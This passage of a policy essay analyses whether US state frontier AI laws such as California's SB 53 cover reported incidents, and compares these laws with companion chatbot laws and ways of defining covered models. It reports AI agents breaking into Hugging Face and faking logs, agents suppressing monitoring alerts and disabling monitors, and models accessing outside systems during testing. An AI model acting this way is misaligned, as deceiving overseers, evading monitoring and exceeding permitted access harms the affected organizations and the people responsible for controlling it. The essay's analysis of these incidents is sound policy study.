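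Arnold and Llerena object that this reverses the proper order. Officials often cannot tell whether an incident shows increased risk until they have the information a report is meant to provide. Members of the public can also report incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself, but the office has to review only developers' reports.

### Other incidents in 2026

In November, California alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI models had accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on the allegation, and it is unclear how much data the models reached. If the allegation is true, the models were probably frontier models, and OpenAI's development or testing would have contributed to the access. Entering a system without permission could count as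 a cyberattack, a term the law doesn't define. Access to several websites might count as one incident or several.

The definition covers harm outside California, so the location would not matter. But there is no sign of injury, or of property damage close to the required scale. Even if the models had copied the private records of millions of people, that might not count as property damage, because the government would still have its data and the people would have lost their privacy, which is not obviously property. A company's trade secrets are different, because they can lose their value once others have them. Without an injury, a materialized catastrophic risk or proof that the models deceived OpenAI, the Australian case is not a reportable incident either.

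Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests after OpenAI's disclosure. In July it announced three incidents, each involving unauthorized access by Claude models to one outside organization's systems. The models were probably frontier models, and their conduct fits the cyberattack provision if nobody was meaningfully supervising them. It fits the provision on evading control less well than OpenAI's case does. According to the Assembly's background paper, the models had reached the internet inadvertently through a misconfigured test environment, and using a connection the developer left open by mistake is not clearly evasion.

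Anthropic's tests contributed to all three breaches. Each breach was probably a separate incident, and the Assembly's account mentions no injuries, large losses or deception. It therefore describes neither a catastrophe nor a reportable incident. Mission Local concludes that SB 53 did not cover the breaches or similar incidents at Meta.

A later episode at OpenAI comes closer to the rule on deception. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says the company reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If this happened during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations does not apply. But the agents must have actually used deception, not just been capable of it. Suppressing an alert so that nobody notices a problem is probably deceptive,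 while openly switching off a monitor may not be. The state would also have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, which should be easier when it disables the safeguard meant to catch dangerous behaviour.

### What keeps these incidents out

The harm requirements are the main reason actual incidents are excluded. California's complaint says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had made 27 of those incidents public. The claims remain unproven, and the figure is not a count of successful attacks. Unless somebody was hurt, all of these incidents could fall outside the provision on loss of control.

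The faked logs would probably have been enough to make the Hugging Face intrusion reportable under the July 2025 draft of SB 53, which did not require that a model's deception demonstrate increased risk. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed SB 1047 would also have covered the intrusion. This is plausible because that bill did not require anyone to have been hurt, though the state would still have needed to show an increased risk of critical harm.

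Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to expand the law. Its proposal would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise that company's confidential information. This closely describes the Hugging Face intrusion and does not depend on anyone being injured.

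OpenAI's voluntary disclosure policy, published on September 16, also sets a lower threshold for disclosure than the statute. The company said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". But CNA reports that AI companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

An incident that fits none of the statutory categories can still break other laws. On November 16, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". As press accounts describe them, neither claim depends on 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The state is seeking civil penalties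 of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. It also wants court orders to change how OpenAI operates and to make it give up profits. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird has joined a coalition of states that says OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products poses "an imminent risk of substantial harm". Such a risk alone would not trigger a report under the frontier laws, because their 24-hour rule applies only once a critical safety incident has occurred.

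## Why everyday assistants are left to other laws

As the law firm Goodwin notes, SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risk rather than "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns", but chat assistants are not exempt from it. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company that offers the public an assistant running on its new frontier model is deploying that model, so it must publish a transparency report on it.

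An ordinary assistant can also help cause a catastrophe. If a beginner uses one to make a pathogen, the statutory definition applies as it would to a specialised research tool, even if the developer intended the assistant for writing emails.

The frontier laws leave out most of the harm that assistants do in everyday use, such as giving bad medical advice, treating groups unequally, exposing private information or encouraging emotional dependence. They also leave out the many businesses that only build on somebody else's model. People have offered several reasons for keeping the laws narrow, and most support one of these omissions much better than the other.

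In their statements on the frontier bills, the sponsors don't explain why the bills omit everyday harm. Senator Wiener called for guardrails around "the largest, most powerful AI systems" in his statement on SB 1047, which appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). In Illinois, the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said that SB 315 guarded against "the most catastrophic risks", according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Neither mentioned ordinary assistants. Mary Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsor, said lawmakers could not repeat the approach they had taken to social media. But her bill leaves out gradual, personal harm, which is much of what people blame on social media.

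### Control of the model

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models wrote that frontier laboratories "possess the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks". This supports placing duties on the developer. Training determines much of what a model can do, and only the company that trains it can test it before anyone else has access. That company also holds the weights and can protect them from theft, while a bank that rents the model for its help desk can do neither.

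The Center for Data Innovation puts consumer harms such as discrimination, surveillance and data misuse in a separate layer of law, with rules that apply to how people use a system rather than how they build it. Whether a hiring tool discriminates, for example, depends partly on what the employer asks it and what the employer does with the answers, and the model's developer may not know either.

This is a good reason to exempt businesses that only build on other people's models, but a weaker reason to omit every consumer harm, because some begin in training. In its September 2025 analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described chatbots "designed to maximize personal engagement through flattery and sycophancy". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Developers can measure it before release and train against it,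 much as they can with dangerous knowledge of chemistry.

The developer also has less control than the argument assumes. In 2024, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared two figures for OpenAI's models. According to a leak that they thought roughly right, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI said that fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, about 200,000 tokens, was enough to start changing a model's behaviour, which is one token for every 65 million in the original training. The committee therefore doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety after others had fine-tuned it.

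A law that applied only to products on sale would also miss a model that escaped during testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were being tested and had no customers. The committee's 2025 analysis warned that "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment", and quoted the Working Group's concern that capable systems may learn to deceive people and get around oversight.

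SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use and send summaries to the state. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish these assessments, but a late amendment made them confidential. The danger of internal use is a convincing reason for a frontier law to cover more than products, but it doesn't explain why the law should ignore the ordinary harms of products, since a legislature could regulate both.

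### Rare disasters and common harms

The Working Group sorted AI risks by the evidence for them, following an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The group found clear, established evidence of harm from scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable answers and privacy violations. It found unclear but growing evidence of risks from AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, loss of control and large-scale effects on jobs.

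These two groups of harms arguably need different remedies. Legislators can learn from the complaints and lawsuits that frequent harms produce, and then require specific fixes. Courts can also compensate each victim, however inadequately. With an engineered epidemic, there may be no earlier cases to learn from, and compensation would do little good. The state needs information beforehand, which safety frameworks and risk assessments are supposed to provide.

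The main premise of this argument came from the Working Group, which held that good policy can be based on simulation and reasoning as well as observed harm. It wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would do extensive damage. The committee's 2024 analysis quoted a similar warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that waiting for concrete harms would almost certainly mean regulating too late.

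An amendment to Illinois' SB 315 made clear that the frontier law gives private citizens no new right to sue. But SB 317, in the same package, would require companies to tell customers when they are talking to an automated system and would let customers sue if they suffered damages from a violation, according to CBS News' *Illinois Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*.

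But the Working Group's best-known historical example doesn't fit the division. Strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, and tobacco companies confirmed the danger in their own research while publicly emphasising doubt. The committee used this history to justify SB 53's transparency reports. Yet smoking usually kills people one at a time over decades, so its deaths could never count under a rule limited to casualties from a single incident. The tobacco case is at least as good an argument for making AI companies disclose what they know about slow, individual harm.

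The group advised concentrating on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to that of earlier technology, but this doesn't separate the two kinds of harm either. An assistant that gives bad medical advice may add little risk, because a search engine can return the same advice. But an assistant can also remember a lonely teenager's troubles and discuss them every night for six months, which a search engine can't do. The committee used marginal risk to explain the conduct it included in SB 53's definition, not what it left out.

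SB 53 may leave everyday assistants to other laws partly because it was meant to carry out the recommendations of a report that set most everyday uses aside. The report came from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which focused on frontier models because that was how it understood Governor Newsom's request. The group expressly left out AI's effects on work, the environmental effects of data centres and "the full range of specific ways in which AI capabilities can be misused".

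### Small firms and votes

Companies and legislators also defended narrow laws as protection for small businesses. OpenAI told Illinois senators that a standard for the "most capable" models and the worst potential harms would let smaller companies thrive while protecting consumers, according to Shaw Local. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, since a law limited to the worst harms would add no duties for ChatGPT's everyday effects.

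SB 315 requires audits only of frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but some small companies were still worried. Jeremy Kudon, who runs a coalition of start-ups called the American Innovators Network, told senators that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for companies with few lawyers or none. He also worried that the definition of a frontier model would cover small companies that adapt open models, though a company that makes only small changes to somebody else's model would probably not be a frontier developer.

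Protecting small firms is a reason to limit which companies a law covers, but not which harms it covers. Illinois could have required the same large developers to report on self-harm among their users without adding any paperwork for start-ups.

The political argument for a narrow bill is that it is more likely to become law. California's committee staff wrote that lawmakers had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns"; the Senate had already passed an earlier version 37 to 0. SB 315 passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, said as an outside observer that SB 315 built on approaches that lawmakers "believed were politically achievable".

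There is little evidence that lawmakers traded away consumer harms. The committee's list of amendments that narrowed SB 53 includes dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but not removing a consumer harm.

Elsewhere in the Illinois package, a committee unanimously approved a bill on chatbots and self-harm, which suggests that everyday harm wasn't too controversial in itself. But bills on personal data and rent-setting software advanced along party lines. SB 315 might therefore have lost some support if it had been combined with the other bills, though none of the sponsors quoted in these accounts gave that as a reason for keeping them separate.

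### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

Before any of these laws passed, California's governor argued that a frontier law should look at how people use AI. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the central issue was whether to base regulation on the cost and computation needed to build a model or on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He made two objections to using cost and computation.

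The first was that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. Smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered, or more dangerous, so a law that applied only to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" and might also hold back useful innovation.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored the setting in which people use a model. He wrote that it applied stringent standards "to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk environment, took part in critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

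Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. But he wanted any such law to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading, and to keep pace with the technology. He also pointed out that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks from AI. Wiener called the veto a setback for "everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*.

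Newsom's point about setting is persuasive for some harms but not others. When a bank uses a model to turn down loans, its use matters far more than its size. A small model's decisions can be as discriminatory as a large one's, and the same model does no such harm when customers use it to look up the bank's opening hours. But a regulator can learn little from the setting about the risk that a model will help someone make a weapon, because a person can ask for that help through a homework assistant. Someone who steals the weights can also use the model in any setting they choose.

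His complaint about basic functions was also somewhat unfair, because SB 1047 would have required a developer to assess and protect the model as a whole, not to run a separate safety process for each basic function.

SB 53 addressed part of Newsom's objection to SB 1047. SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to put safeguards in place and be able to shut the model down. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The penalty for a first violation could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the compute used to train the model. SB 53 replaced most of this with duties to publish and report, so a developer whose model performs only basic functions now faces a much lighter burden. The Working Group's report also supplied some of the evidence Newsom had asked for.

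SB 53 made only a small concession on model size. It kept the compute threshold but acknowledged in its findings that smaller models might one day pose catastrophic risks. It made no concession on where models are used, since none of its coverage tests depends on whether a model makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. Newsom still signed it and presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The considerations he had found missing from SB 1047 appear instead in laws about particular products and decisions.

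### Laws on companions and decisions

California's SB 243, which Newsom signed two weeks after SB 53, regulates companion chatbots. New York has had a law on AI companions since November 2025, and Illinois senators proposed one in SB 316. The table describes the California and New York laws as enacted and the Illinois bill as it left committee in May 2026.

| Law or bill | How it defines the product | Main exclusions |
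|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | A chatbot that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations | Bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help; some video game characters and simple voice assistants |
| New York's AI companion law | A system designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue | Systems used only for customer service or internal business purposes, and those designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help |
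| Illinois SB 316 | A chatbot designed for social or emotional interaction | Customer service chatbots and the like |

None of these definitions mentions training compute or company revenue. A two-person start-up whose companion app runs on a small model can be covered.

The definitions differ most over general-purpose assistants. California's depends on what the chatbot is capable of, so an assistant sold for office work could qualify if people can also form a relationship with it. The state's exclusion for productivity tools covers only bots used solely for such purposes, and many people ask the same assistant for help with spreadsheets and with loneliness. New York's definition depends on what the system is designed to do and lists three features joined by "and", one of which is asking unprompted questions about feelings. The company behind an assistant that never does this has a good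 argument that New York's law doesn't apply.

Both enacted laws require the operator, the company that offers the chatbot to users, to have a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and to direct users to crisis services. In New York, the operator must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation. California requires a similar notice whenever a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, California also requires it to remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and to have measures against sexually explicit material.

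From July 2027, SB 243 also requires operators in California to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, so the state can track the number over time. The frontier laws leave this gap because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by single incidents, and a thousand separate crises can't be added together to meet the definition. Users injured by a violation of SB 243 can also sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

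Laws on automated decisions apply based on how a system is used rather than the relationship it offers. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 places duties on developers and deployers of "high-risk AI systems" used in consequential decisions about consumers, such as those on jobs, housing, credit, insurance and education, according to the National Law Review. Under that approach, the same model is high-risk when it ranks job applicants but not when it writes a party invitation.

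Colorado's 2026 law, SB 26-189, concerns automated decision-making technology. The Center for Data Innovation groups it with amendments to Illinois's Human Rights Act and California's rules on automated decisions as laws that regulate how AI is used. This approach is much closer than SB 53's to the one Newsom described in his veto message, because whether the law applies depends on the consequences for the person affected.

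The other bills in the Illinois package were narrower still. Senator Laura Ellman, who sponsored the companion bill, said the senators wanted to protect people in specific areas where AI was already causing problems. This is how the bills stood in May 2026, leaving aside SB 315, SB 316 and SB 317:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| SB 318 | Ban the use of bots for mass purchases of event tickets |
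| SB 340 | Let people opt out of data collection for personalised advertising, and ban the sale of personal data to influence decisions on loans, jobs or insurance |
| SB 343 | Ban landlords from indirectly coordinating rents through third-party services |
| SB 415 | Restrict facial recognition on school cameras |
| SB 416 | Ban teachers from using AI to assign grades, and require school boards to approve AI use in student work |

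CBS News notes that SB 340 doesn't mention AI directly. Its rules would apply whether a company analysed the data with a frontier model or a spreadsheet. This makes sense for privacy, because selling people's data harms them in much the same way whichever tool the company used.

### Where the laws overlap

Companies that build or use the same model can fall under different laws. For example, a large developer might train a frontier model, run its own assistant on it and rent the model to other businesses.

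| Business | Frontier laws | Companion laws | Colorado's approach to automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, running a general assistant | Covered | Probably covered in California, less clearly in New York | Depends on what the system is used to decide |
| A start-up selling a companion app that runs on the model | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A bank whose help desk only answers customers' questions | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
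| A bank using the model to decide on loans | Not covered | Not covered | Covered for consumers in Colorado |

The developer has to comply with both kinds of law. SB 53's duties add to those under other laws rather than replacing them. A developer with an excellent plan for preventing biological attacks would therefore have no defence under SB 243 if it had no protocol for suicidal users. SB 53 overrides local rules only on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so it doesn't stop a city from regulating companion apps.

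The same change to a product can also matter under one kind of law and not the other. Suppose the developer lets its assistant remember users from one conversation to the next by adding ordinary software that stores notes outside the model. The model hasn't changed, so the developer probably doesn't owe a new transparency report under SB 53. But memory is one of the three features in New York's definition of a companion, so the update could bring the assistant under that law if it already had the other two.

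Another gap is in whistleblower protection. In June 2024, current and former staff of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which the committee quoted at the start of its SB 1047 analysis. The risks they listed included deeper inequality, manipulation and loss of control. SB 53's new whistleblower chapter protects only staff who handle safety-incident risk, and only when they report catastrophic danger or violations of the frontier law. An engineer with evidence that an assistant was worsening teenagers' depression would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report violations of law.

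### The dispute over present and speculative harm

A long-standing objection to laws like SB 53 is that they distract from the people AI is already hurting. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful models, warning among other things of a loss of control of civilisation. Four researchers, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, replied that the letter focused on imagined future dangers and ignored the harms companies were causing with systems already deployed. The same objection applies to a law concerned only with catastrophe.

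The committee's own analysis gives the objection some support. Its staff wrote that deepfakes, bias, unreliable answers, privacy violations, copyright infringement, environmental damage and the displacement of workers had already had real-world effects. They called widespread social harm from malicious actors and loss of control "more speculative". SB 53 defines catastrophic risk almost entirely in terms of the second group.

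Lawsuits have since alleged specific harms from assistants. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion service Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship. A federal judge let most of her claims go ahead in 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the product caused his death. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility.

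These cases support the objection because each alleges a serious harm to an identifiable person, while nobody has yet died in an incident that clearly meets the definition of catastrophic risk. The cases don't prove how often assistants cause the kind of deaths they allege.

Supporters of frontier laws reply that the lack of a past disaster is a poor reason not to guard against a future one. The international report that the Working Group relied on calls the problem an "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for proof may leave governments no time to respond to a sudden jump in capabilities. The Working Group compared this to the early internet, whose designers built it for a small, trusted community. Weaknesses that would have been easier to fix at the start became very hard to remove once many people depended on the network.

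Calling these risks "speculative" has also become harder to justify. In June 2025 the Working Group listed AI-enabled hacking among the risks with growing but unclear evidence. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to. Unsupervised hacking by AI models is therefore no longer just a prediction, though the intrusion did limited damage, so it doesn't prove that a billion-dollar attack is likely.

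Supporters can also point out that a state can regulate both frontier models and everyday assistants. California enacted its companion chatbot law two weeks after its frontier law, and SB 53 preserves the remedies available under existing law. The Garcia and Raine families did not need a frontier law to sue. As the Working Group observed, courts apply existing law to new technology even when the legislature has not acted.

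But the group also called litigation "inherently reactive and piecemeal", and the history of tobacco supports this. The industry's main settlement with the states came in 1998, more than forty years after the early studies. It required estimated payments of $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years, but by then smoking had done enormous damage to public health.

The objection is therefore a better argument for extending the frontier laws' method to everyday assistants than for having no frontier laws. SB 53 is based on the idea that companies should have to disclose what they know about their models when the public needs to know it. A developer may well have internal research on how many users become dependent on its assistant, or how often its safeguards fail for people in distress. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to publish any of this, and SB 243 requires it to disclose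 little more than its crisis protocol and a yearly count of referrals.

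## Defining frontier models by what they can do

Governor Newsom objected that SB 1047 regulated models based on their size instead of the danger they posed. A legislature could meet that objection by regulating models based on what they can do. For example, a law could cover any model able to guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. None of the three state laws does this, although lawmakers wrote them because they feared such capabilities.

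The main difficulty is circularity. Suppose a law requires weapons testing for every model that could help a beginner make a pathogen. A developer would have to test its model to learn whether the law requires the test. A careful company will test anyway, but a careless one can truthfully say it doesn't know whether the law applies.

Timing is also a problem, because a developer can't test a model before it exists. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models pointed out that a developer can hardly be expected to follow rules about its training data if it learns only after release that the law covers it.

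Laws on other products also depend on tests. The Working Group gives the example of US law limiting lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million. Toy makers know beforehand that they must comply because the limit applies to products for children aged 12 and under. Laboratories also have established methods for measuring lead. An AI law needs a similar feature that developers can see in advance, so that they know to test, and the state laws use training compute for this purpose.

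### Five coverage tests compared

The table compares five coverage tests on four standards. Early notice, simplicity and outside verification are among the standards that California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* sets for reviewing SB 53's definitions. The table adds the fourth, which is how well each test fits the harm that lawmakers fear.

| Coverage test | Known before training? | Simple to determine? | Can outsiders verify it? | Fit to the harm |
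|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Usually, from the planned run | Fairly | Only with access to computing records | Indirect |
| Company revenue | Yes, if the test uses last year's figure | Yes | Often, from company accounts | Poor |
| Score on general benchmarks | No, the developer can only forecast it | Yes, once the law names the test and the conditions | Yes, if they can use the model | Indirect |
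| Dangerous-capability tests | No | No, they need specialists and judgement | Partly, if they can test the model without its safeguards | Close |
| Designation by officials | Only if officials give an early opinion | Easy for the developer, hard for the officials | Only if officials publish their criteria and results | Depends on the criteria |

Revenue does best on California's three standards and worst on the fourth. Dangerous-capability tests show roughly the opposite pattern, except on verification, where they have one advantage over compute. The Working Group noted that outsiders may be able to repeat a risk evaluation, whereas checking a compute total may require monitoring the developer's hardware. This advantage is smaller in practice because safeguards hide some of what a model can do and outsiders have no access to models that a company uses only internally.

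Verification matters because a company that decides for itself whether a law covers it has a reason to decide that it doesn't. The Working Group warned that this can lead to widespread inaction, and cited earlier AI policy in New York.

California's three standards concern whether a definition is workable, so a definition could meet all of them and still cover the wrong models. The Working Group recommended starting from the purpose of the law and then considering practical limits. It suggested that if the purpose is to discourage misuse of dangerous capabilities, sorting developers by their models' evaluation results may be appropriate. By that reasoning, a law about catastrophic misuse should define models by compute only if defining them by capability is impractical.

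### The benchmark clause in SB 1047

California's lawmakers tried a version of a capability test. In March 2024, SB 1047 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered a model trained with fewer, if it used enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26-operation model from 2024. The bill measured performance with benchmarks commonly used to assess general ability. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of the bill, presents the performance clause as an answer to worries that more efficient training would soon make the compute figure inadequate.

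The clause would have covered a 2027 model that needed only 2 × 10^25 operations to match a 10^26-operation model from 2024. Because the text named a year, the required performance would have stayed the same as training required less compute, which suits a law concerned with a fixed level of danger. The clause also eased the circularity because it depended on what performance one could reasonably expect, which a developer could forecast before training from its planned compute and its smaller models.

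But developers would have had to estimate the benchmark scores of a model that nobody had built, with nothing to compare their estimates to. In his explanation of the bill, which the Senate Judiciary Committee reproduced, Senator Wiener wrote that the largest models so far had probably used only about 10^25 operations. He also acknowledged that more compute raises average performance fairly predictably, but performance on any one task less predictably. A particular dangerous skill is therefore harder to forecast than a general score.

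A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice. It also argued that a small or less capable model could be more dangerous than a large one, so the bill covered both too much and too little. That criticism applies to general benchmarks as much as to compute, since high scores in mathematics and history don't show that a model can help someone grow a virus. The committee's staff agreed that the definition lacked clarity and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. Wiener promised to work on the definition.

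By July, the California Legislature had removed the clause from its *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The amended text determined which models were covered by their training compute and the cost of that compute. The developer of a covered model then had to assess, before using or releasing it, whether it was reasonably capable of causing or enabling a critical harm.

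The July text also dropped an exemption for harmless models. Under the March version, a developer could avoid the main safeguards by making a "positive safety determination", certifying under penalty of perjury that it could reasonably exclude any hazardous capability. The developer had to consider this before training began, so it might have had to certify what a model could do before the model existed. The bill excused good-faith mistakes if the developer reported them within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model.

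Lawmakers also loosened the bill's testing requirements. In July, the bill required a developer's safety protocol to identify the specific tests and results that would give reasonable assurance of safety. The version that the California Legislature passed in August required only a testing procedure designed with reasonable care. The looser requirement may be more realistic, because a company can't easily name in advance the score that would show a new kind of model to be safe.

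### The European Union's presumption

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to defining its top category by capability. It imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category that covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of California's figure. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced models.

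The presumption avoids this circularity by putting the burden of proof on the developer. The Act covers a mediocre model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations before anyone has tested it. The developer then has a reason to run good tests and show the results to the European Commission, because convincing the Commission would free it from the extra duties. California's SB 53 exempts the same model from the start, but it would cover an equally mediocre model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and give its developer no way to seek an exemption.

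European officials can also add models that fall below the compute figure. According to the Working Group, they may consider benchmark results, the size of the data set, the cost and energy used in training, and the number of parameters and users. A scientific panel can alert them to models that the numerical thresholds miss. The Act could therefore cover a small distilled model with unusual abilities, whereas the state laws have no way to cover it.

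Some of these criteria have little to do with catastrophe. Having 10,000 registered business users counts as a sign that a model has a high impact on the European market, but it doesn't affect whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

The comparison with "the most advanced" models causes more trouble, because the standard rises as models improve. Suppose the best models of 2026 can help a beginner make a pathogen, and the best models of 2029 are far more capable. A developer that releases a copy of a 2026 model in 2029 could argue that the model no longer has high-impact capabilities, even though it would be just as dangerous. SB 1047's benchmark clause would have kept covering such a model, because it compared every later model with a fixed 2024 standard.

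### Designation by officials

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs federal agencies to develop classified benchmarks for models' ability to carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, then consults other officials and determines which models are "covered frontier models".

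Developers take part voluntarily. They can ask whether a model still under development qualifies, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

The order avoids the circularity as long as developers come forward, because a developer doesn't need to know its model's abilities before asking. The benchmarks also measure the feared capability directly, but they cover only cyber capability, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify.

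The arrangement does badly on California's other standards. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that the order does not define a covered frontier model. Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House announced in August that it had finished the framework, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date. In mid-October the government had still not released the framework, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

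News reports have given conflicting hints about which models officials would vet. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the vetting would apply only to top-tier models from US developers. But the headline of DiMolfetta's later article (2026), *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, suggests a much wider ambition. A company making a cheap but capable model couldn't tell from these reports whether officials would want to see it.

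There are legitimate reasons for secrecy. Semafor's columnist suggested that the government may learn things about offensive cyber capabilities that it wants to keep private. Secret questions are also harder to train a model on, which makes the scores more trustworthy.

But officials can publish the rule while keeping the test questions secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export controls have long used public thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She proposes a public compute or capability screen that would tell developers whether to expect a review, while the tests themselves would stay classified.

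The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects instead that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. The paper recommends using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, while leaving the final decision to the agencies. The centres don't depend on money from AI developers, and they already have secure facilities for classified work.

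It is unclear how voluntary the process is. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. But De Mooy reports that while agencies were preparing the framework, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. That action might make developers hesitant to decline.

The Center for Data Innovation proposes a more open official definition. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works with companies on AI testing, to define frontier models by capabilities relevant to the risks. That body would consult the private sector and update the definition regularly. If it published clear criteria, developers could at least prepare for them.

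The proposal leaves open how the federal centre would find the models it needed to test, so the centre would probably still need a screen based on compute or something similar. The Center for Data Innovation also wants the definition to cover relatively few models, but that may become impossible if many more models gain dangerous capabilities.

### Thresholds that developers set themselves

The state laws require covered developers to assess their models' capabilities. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks in which they set their own capability thresholds. No state official has to approve the thresholds.

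OpenAI and Anthropic already had such documents when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The table paraphrases the main thresholds in the versions in force at the time, OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* and Anthropic's May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| Capability | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons, lower threshold | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
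| Help with weapons, higher threshold | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human intervention | Substantially improves the weapons work of a moderately resourced state programme |
| Cyberattacks, lower threshold | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities | No formal threshold, though the company planned to investigate the capability |
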